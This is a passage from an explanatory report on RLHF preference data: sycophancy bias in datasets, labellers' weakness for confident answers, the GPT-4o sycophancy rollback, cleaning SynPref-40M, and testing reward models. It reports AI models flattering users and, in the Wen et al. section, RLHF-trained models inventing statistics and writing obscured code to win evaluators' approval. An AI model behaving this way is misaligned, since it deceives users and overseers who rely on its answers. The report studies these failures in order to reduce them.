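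The link to preference data is more complicated, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable response wins, when they differ |
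|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (now Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and point out that it is often strongest where the user is right. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that labellers teach models to flatter. The last column, calculated from the others, is less reassuring, because a 59% win rate is about as large as the preference for longer answers in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, which was enough to change the trained policies considerably. The preference also persists in some cases where agreement is wrong. When Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the chosen response was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment,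 which samples people from five countries to study differences in values, the difference was −2.3 points.

The datasets differ in their labellers, prompts and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these reduced the preference for agreement in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative labellers and rebalancing the data so that agreement isn't rewarded when the user is wrong. They did not train a model on rebalanced data to test this.

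Shapira and colleagues examined how a reward model's preference for agreement carries over to the policy. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common as N grew, while on the rest it made agreement less common. The average scores therefore predicted the direction of change, although a reward model can also favour a false answer because it lacks the factual knowledge to recognise the error.

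Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible. The method requires a program that reliably detects agreement. They didn't test the penalty themselves, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method, adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Best-of-N sampling then selected more truthful responses than it did without the request.

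Another option is to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. Lambert leaves open whether to do this. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it would reduce sycophancy, because a separate judge is less likely to share the writer's mistaken belief, but they offer no experiment to support this. Separating the roles wouldn't help with misconceptions that most people hold.

### Confidence over accuracy

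Checking a fact takes longer than noticing a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate model outputs from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid the instruction from the labellers, and carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the cautious outputs contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because in an attention check the workers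 gave the lower rating to an answer written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, though better answers may simply sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality, but those models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable labellers as partial remedies, but didn't test them.

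### Wrong answers that persuade

A policy that trains on such judgements could learn to make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it solved programming problems. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then had people evaluate outputs for 250 questions per task, from both before and after training.

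For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the code, ten students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
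|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The trained models invented statistics, picked out favourable quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard.

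The setup was less realistic than it appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the reward models for the passage task never received the passages. The policy received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Neither the reward models nor the policy could learn much about correctness, but the policy could still learn to sound convincing.

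The critics repaired the setup that used Arena votes by switching to a newer model that could take in the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right, but probably not the whole original result. The critics had enough computing power to repair only one of the three setups, and they did not repeat the human evaluation. They report that the original team defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design.

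Wen and colleagues' human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model is trained on a reward computed without access to the facts, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Rewarding actual correctness was the most effective countermeasure in the original experiments, improving accuracy and producing far fewer misleading outputs. A detector based on the model's internal activations did little better than guessing, although a similar one had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to sabotage code.

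### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Some concerned memory and fresher data, and one added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published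 no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs data may not have been the only cause, or even the largest.

A small change in the reward weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.5 points more than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward gives the flattering one 1 point more. With 80% of the weight on the main reward and 20% on the thumbs reward, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training pushes the policy towards flattery.

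Three checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's standard test sets generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they share the bias of a reward built from users' ratings and are poorly suited to catching it.

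OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer users an optional early trial, and announce changes more clearly. An earlier OpenAI note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to refine the training methods and standing instructions. OpenAI did not say whether it would stop using thumbs data as a reward.

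### A short audit for dataset builders

A dataset builder can check for these biases before training any model. The builder first measures four features of every response: its length, whether it contains a list, how many hedging phrases such as "I'm not sure" it uses, and how far it agrees with the user. A short program can measure the first three. An AI model or a person has to judge agreement, and should also record whether the user's claim is true. For each feature, the builder then takes the pairs in which the two responses differ and counts how often labellers chose the response with more of it. With 1,000 such pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The builder should count separately for each subject and for true and false claims, because opposite preferences can cancel out in an overall average.

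The next step is to train a classifier on these features alone. Sharma and colleagues' statistical model is a good pattern:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(f_i(A) - f_i(B)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its learned weight. If the weight for lists is 0.4, a response with a list beats an otherwise similar response without one about 60% of the time. The builder should test the classifier on held-out prompts and compare it with a reward model that uses the full text. If the reward model predicts 70% of labels and the four features predict 66%, most of what the reward model has learned could be a preference for surface features. It could also be real quality that correlates with length, and the builder can only tell which by checking the answers.

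To check whether the original labellers overvalued length, the builder could draw 150 pairs in which the longer response won and 150 in which the shorter one won. New labellers judge the pairs without seeing the original labels, with plenty of time, web search and a way to run code. They should list the factual errors in each response before they choose. The tools should supply sources instead of verdicts, because Schroeder and colleagues found that people readily adopt a model's suggested label. If the new labellers reverse 20 labels in each group, the original errors probably had little to do with length. If they reverse 34 of the labels that favoured the longer response and 6 of the others, the original labellers probably overvalued length. The same design works for lists, confidence and agreement.

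The audit would miss any bias whose feature isn't on the list. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening words of a response have too much influence on the choice. Vagueness and jargon would also need their own measurements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a bias that comes from a change in the labeller's state, which features of the text may not reveal.

Relabelling can't settle questions of taste or value, where there is no fact to check, and a persuasive wrong answer may fool the second group of labellers too. If both responses flatter the user equally, comparing them won't reveal the flattery. The policy may also learn a form of persuasion during training that isn't in the dataset, so the trained model needs its own tests for sycophancy and factual accuracy.

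## Cleaning and relabelling large datasets

Checking a few hundred pairs can reveal a fault in a dataset, but having people correct 40 million pairs one by one would be too expensive. Instead, people can check a small share, and models can use those labels to sort the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe SynPref-40M in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and they believed it was the largest preference dataset cleaned this way. Their team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contain text written by language models. The team kept 26 million pairs and used them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

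### People, tools and a search for similar mistakes

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, giving the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the question about the South African president, the guideline might give most weight to naming the current president and treat a caveat as a small bonus.

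Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, checked some of the pairs with these notes to hand. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and get an AI model to run any code. They could also consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, nine months of work would produce around 100,000 labels.

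The human labels formed a "gold" set for testing, while labels from AI judges formed a "silver" set for training. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. It then searched the unchecked pairs for ones that resembled the model's mistakes and uncertain cases. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human label, the number of similar pairs to fetch is

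$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. At a confidence of 0.7, the formula gives 2.4, so the search fetches 3 pairs. At 0.4 the model has preferred the wrong response, so the search fetches 8. The number drops from 8 to 4 as soon as $p$ passes 0.5, which concentrates the effort on outright mistakes, but even a confident correct prediction brings in one new pair.

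AI judges then labelled the new pairs. Their prompts contained almost the same instructions the annotators followed, along with up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled. Several models judged each pair, with the responses in random order. The team combined their verdicts and added the resulting labels to the silver set for the next round.

### Agreement between models

The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. A pair kept its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage gave that label a probability above 50%. Otherwise, the AI judges decided the label, again using human examples for reference.

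A further check used a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified. The check kept a pair if the original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model or the AI judges. For example, if a public dataset marks the Zuma answer as chosen but the gold model scores the Ramaphosa answer higher, the pair goes into the discard pool, however the best reward model and the AI judges rank the two answers.

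That pool held about 14 million pairs. The team then reversed the labels of discarded pairs, so that the Ramaphosa answer became the chosen one, and trained an experimental model on these pairs as well.

People who checked a sample of the filter's decisions agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. At 86% agreement, the checkers still disagreed with about one in seven of the kept labels, which would be 3.6 million in a set of 26 million. Some of these are probably labels for pairs on which people disagree with each other.

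### Which steps helped

Liu and colleagues measured how much each step changed a reward model's average score across several benchmarks, which test whether the model prefers the better response. In the first round, filtering new pairs with AI judges that saw no human examples added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points, and showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9.

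A separate experiment compared three ways of working for the human annotators, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The notes and guideline as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Notes, guideline, search engine and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from comparing pairs without tools is therefore too small to trust. Most of the improvement came when labellers used the tools, which included leading chatbots. People alone and AI judges alone both achieved very little. "Human curation" here means people working with AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people label better than AI judges when each works alone.

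The team also relabelled its gold set in several ways and compared the results with the original labels. On objective questions, AI judges alone matched 75% of the original labels, people without AI tools matched 81%, and AI judges given human guidance and similar examples matched 93%. But the original labels came from annotators who used AI tools, so the comparison favours the methods that use AI.

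These comparisons of single steps cover only the first of the eight rounds. A longer experiment followed the scores through all eight, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, plus reversed pairs | Filtered without human guidance | Without human guidance, plus reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
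| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

In the second stage, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the starting data. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

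The poor result for AI judges may be out of date. The early rounds used judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on so many pairs. When it later tested all its judges as one panel, including newer models, the panel averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The team did not repeat the first-round experiment with this stronger panel.

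For teams with less money, the paper gives an example plan with a $50,000 budget, but the plan goes over budget. Its 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 each cost $50,000 together, which leaves nothing for the filtering in the second stage. At the same prices, 50,000 human labels, 200,000 AI labels and 1.5 million automatically filtered pairs would cost exactly $50,000.

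### Policies trained with the new reward models

A better reward model score matters only if it leads to a better policy. The team used old and new Skywork reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning. The paper's appendix gives the results as averages over four chat benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
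| Then RL with an earlier 8B reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Then RL with an earlier 27B reward model | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Then RL with the new 8B reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The new reward model produced the best policy in both cases, while the earlier one of the same size made Llama worse. The size of the gain is less certain than it looks, because the training prompts came from the team's own pool of preference data. The new reward model may have been trained on some of them, which would have made its scores unusually reliable on those prompts. The team also didn't train a policy with a reward model built on the uncleaned pairs, so this test can't separate the benefit of cleaning from that of having more data.

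### Delete or reverse?

Reversing discarded labels helped SynPref-40M considerably, adding 4 points by the eighth round and raising the final models' average from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li (2025) found the opposite in *Clean First, Align Later*, which compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. In one method, six public reward models voted on each pair, and Yeh and Li either removed or reversed the pairs whose labels lost the vote. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the result with DPO and used another reward model to score its answers.

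| Dataset | Uncleaned | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, and reversing the label doesn't help.

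The accuracy of the filter probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. If a filter reverses labels with 92% accuracy, 8% of the reversed labels are wrong. With the older Skywork reward models, which were 60% accurate, 40% would be wrong. The eight-round experiment is consistent with this, since reversing labels without human guidance added only 0.3 points. A team without a reward model trained on carefully verified labels should therefore delete suspicious pairs rather than reverse their labels.

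The right number of pairs to delete is harder to determine. Yeh and Li recommend 20% to 30%, but their results are uneven. On UltraFeedback, removing the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps lowered the average score from 4.11 to 3.99, and removing 40% lowered it to 3.73. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without looking at the labels, raised the score on the other three datasets, though only barely on HelpSteer2. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts rather than more accurate labels.

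### Mistakes that the filter shares

A filter based on agreement catches a wrong label only if the filtering models don't make the same mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, and the reward model also misjudges 20 of the pairs. If its errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors, it matches 64 correct labels and 4 wrong ones, so about 6% of the kept labels are wrong. If it misjudges exactly the same pairs as the labellers, it matches all 100 labels and the filter removes nothing.

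Adding reward models helps less if they share an origin. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard used the same base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six voting reward models from that leaderboard, so the votes may not have been very independent.

A reward model can also be biased towards responses from a particular language model. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a set of 80,000 preference pairs that later became the starting data for SynPref-40M. They selected many of the pairs using scores from a reward model called ArmoRM, which often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from 70-billion-parameter versions. The researchers suspected a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the smaller model's responses, but did not test which correction would work best.

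Some shared biases seem to have survived the cleaning of SynPref-40M. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models preferred the user's wrong answer on 24% and 31% of these questions, compared with 58% and 63% for the two models from other developers.

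All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. Efforts to remove the preference for long answers had gone too far in several of the newer models, which were worse at recognising correct answers to school mathematics problems when the answers were wordy. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation, but this didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with the user.

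Filtering can also remove good labels on hard questions because, as Pan and colleagues note, such questions draw more disagreement. In the SynPref-40M project, annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs, discarded those they couldn't decide, and all followed the same guideline for a given pair. Liu and colleagues accept that this may miss minority preferences and that some discarded pairs weren't wrong or useless, but they didn't study the discarded pairs closely.

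Blind relabelling, which can reveal a length bias, would also work here on random samples of kept and discarded pairs grouped by difficulty. *CleanRM* (2026) avoids deletion by using a few clean labels to correct how the reward model learns from noisy ones.

### Duplicates and test questions

Public preference datasets often include pairs from other public datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of a collection from a group called RLHFlow, which has about 796,000 pairs, including 340,025 from UltraFeedback and 115,396 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A team that trains on both this collection and UltraFeedback will use many of the same pairs twice.

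For SynPref-40M, the team deleted a pair if its conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched those of another pair. Applied literally, this rule keeps both copies of a pair that appears twice with opposite labels, because the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. Sorting the two responses alphabetically before comparing pairs would catch these contradictions. The practical guide *Natural Language Processing* (2026) also advises splitting the data by prompt or conversation, so that related pairs can't appear in both the training and validation sets.

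Overlap with benchmarks is more serious because it inflates the scores developers use to judge a dataset. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team found that UltraFeedback overlapped with the TruthfulQA benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the second version of the Skywork starting data dropped 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the total, that overlapped with prompts in RewardBench.

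The usual check for benchmark contamination looks for runs of identical words. The SynPref-40M team removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, then inspected these initial matches and restored the 23% or so that were false alarms. A 13-word threshold misses shorter prompts, such as the nine-word question "Do you know who the South African president is?" The team later repeated the search with runs as short as five words, used a language model to dismiss matches on common phrases, and found no further contamination.

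*K2-Horizon* (2026) searches for runs of 8 tokens and gives rare ones more weight, but its developers note that this can't find paraphrased or translated questions. NVIDIA's check for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* tries to catch those too. It measures how many runs of 8 and 13 words a training prompt shares with a benchmark question, and how similar their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are. If either score is high enough, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and judges whether the overlap is serious enough to remove the prompt.

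### Sources, licences and a record of changes

Tracing each pair to its original source makes duplicates and leaked test questions easier to find. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) does this for datasets with verifiable answers. It found a problem in one popular training set almost identical to a problem in the MATH-500 test, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1.

The source also determines what a developer may do with the data. *DPO Kernels* (2025) lists the licences of several preference datasets. HH-RLHF and a set of Arena votes have permissive licences (MIT and Apache 2.0, respectively), but the human preferences from AlpacaFarm are for non-commercial use only. A company that mixes all three must be able to find and remove the AlpacaFarm pairs. Looking up every licence by hand is slow, so *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) filtered datasets using records from the Data Provenance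 Initiative, whose contributors check sources and licences manually.

Real conversations can contain personal details. A language model flagged 28,197 SynPref-40M pairs (0.07%) as possibly containing some, and rated 1,478 of them highly sensitive. Most of the more sensitive cases turned out to involve indirect details, such as age or gender, or invented usernames.

*TEDI* (2025) provides a checklist for dataset documentation that covers the purpose and origin of the data, how people collected them, the licences of individual records, privacy rules, versions, audits, and a way to have records removed. A cleaned preference dataset also needs a record, for each pair, of the original label, who or what assigned it, every later change, and the version of the judge or reward model that made the change. If a filter turns out to be biased, the team can then find the labels it reversed and restore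 them.

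## Testing a dataset by training a reward model on it

A team that has cleaned a dataset needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one. A test that takes fairly little compute is to train a reward model on each version, keep everything else the same, and compare the two models. The team compares them first on pairs left out of both training sets, then on public benchmarks, and finally by using each model to choose among a policy's responses.

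Comparing datasets requires keeping everything else the same, because other choices can affect the score more than the data does. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different starting models, data and settings. With the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B as the starting model, the best benchmark score was 66.7 with 80,000 Skywork pairs and 63.5 with 270,000 Tülu 3 pairs. Switching the starting model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised the Tülu score to 69.4, a bigger change than the difference between datasets. With the original starting model and the Tülu pairs, scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

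Identical settings can still favour one dataset. For example, making the same number of passes over each dataset gives the larger one more than three times as many training steps. It is fairer to try the same short list of settings on each dataset and to repeat the best one with several random seeds. Two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the same data with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a one-point lead from single runs is weak evidence that one dataset is better.

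### Held-out pairs

Before training, the team sets aside some prompts with all their response pairs. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. A result near 50% suggests that the labels are very noisy, the responses are too similar, or the reward model has learned almost nothing.

High accuracy is harder to interpret, because it measures agreement with the dataset's own labels. If the labellers always picked the longer response, a reward model could reach 100% by learning to measure length. Cleaning the labels can also raise measured accuracy without improving the reward model. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly will match only 68% of the held-out labels if 20% of them are flipped at random. Correcting the test labels alone raises its measured accuracy to 80%. The team should therefore use the same test pairs for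 the reward models trained before and after cleaning, ideally a few hundred pairs that people have carefully relabelled.

Even with perfect labels, it matters whose responses the pairs contain. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs from the policy they meant to train. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was right on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The one trained only on the policy's pairs was right on 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs would have picked the first, although the second was better at judging the responses it would have to score during the policy's training.

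### What the public benchmarks contain

Outside benchmarks help because their labels don't come from either dataset. The first widely used one was Ai2's 2024 *RewardBench*. It covers chat, reasoning and safety, and many of its rejected responses have a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a factual error. Strong models now score close to the maximum, which leaves little room to separate them. Norman and colleagues measured 94.3% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, excluding ties.

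RewardBench 2 is harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model earns a point only if it scores the good one highest, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users, so a model is less likely to have trained on them. The last column below gives the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the best in the paper.

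| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often deep in the text | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong final answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Mostly, they comply with a request the model should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
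| Ties | 102 | Wrong, where several other answers are right | 81.2 |

The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers' scores should be larger than the spread among the right answers' scores. Otherwise training might push the policy to say "red" every time.

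A dataset builder can learn more from the domain scores than from the average. With Tülu 3 8B as the starting model, training on the Skywork data gave a much higher score on Focus than training on the Tülu data (93.7 against 71.3), but a lower score on Factuality (62.9 against 74.3). Part of the Factuality gap could arise because GPT-4o labelled the Tülu pairs and also helped decide which benchmark responses were accurate. The combined data gave the best average with every starting model.

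*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests taste and correctness separately. One part has 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, each with 32 responses that a program has marked right or wrong. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so the reward model can't succeed by recognising which model wrote the better answer. A reward model can't be expected to match every vote, because voters disagree with each other. In 2024 the best panel of AI judges matched 68.6% of the votes and the best single reward model matched 66.6%.

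RM-Bench tests whether style can mislead a reward model. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts has three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed in markdown. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The wrong response has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" comparisons, the right response does in the three "easy" ones, and the styles match in the three "normal" ones. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style and guessed when styles matched would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing on every comparison, so the three scores are worth reading separately.

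*Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared reward models on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. A generative reward model built on Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2 and 91.5 on RM-Bench, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 84.1 and 92.8. These are the top scores in that comparison, but not necessarily records. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter model with a 122-billion-parameter one lowered the scores to 82.9 and 84.2, so a larger judge isn't always better.

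### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-N is closer to real use. The team grades the responses each reward model selects with a test that doesn't depend on the reward model. The policy's N responses to each prompt can be reused for every reward model, so adding another dataset to the comparison requires little more than training and running its reward model.

Best-of-N can disagree with pairwise accuracy, because only the top response counts. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about the South African president, and two invented reward models score them:

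| Response | True quality | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names Ramaphosa, suggests checking | 9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B: names Ramaphosa in a long history of the office | 7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| C: names Zuma | 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| D: describes the South African flag | 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

X orders four of the six possible pairs correctly, and its only mistakes are placing C above A and B. Y orders three correctly, the ones that include A. X is therefore more accurate, at 67% against 50%, but it ranks the false Zuma answer highest, while Y ranks the best response highest.

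Over many prompts, such reversals mostly average out. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They also tried responses from stronger models, but these were right so often that the choice of reward model made little difference. A team should pick a policy that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the test prompts.

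### From the reward model to the trained policy

Malik and colleagues then used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and DPO on the Tülu pairs raised that average to 60.3. The table shows six of the PPO runs.

| Reward model's starting point | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
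| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. Low scores predicted bad policies, but among reward models that matched the policy, those that scored between about 50 and 68 worked equally well.

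The Llama-based reward models also did well at best-of-16, so they could recognise good responses. Malik and colleagues attribute the models' failure under PPO to the mismatch with the policy, and lowering the drift penalty didn't prevent the failure. The two models are more closely related than "different families" suggests, because both come from the same Llama 3.1 base and differ only in later training. The team avoided reward models with a different tokenizer from the policy's, so the experiment doesn't cover pairings such as Qwen with Llama.

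The Skywork pairs rank above the Tülu pairs on RewardBench 2 but below them in both best-of-16 and PPO. PPO used prompts from the Tülu collection, which favoured the Tülu data, but a developer's own prompts would also favour some datasets over others. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. For a dataset test, that means starting the reward model from the policy's own supervised version and testing on prompts like those planned for training.

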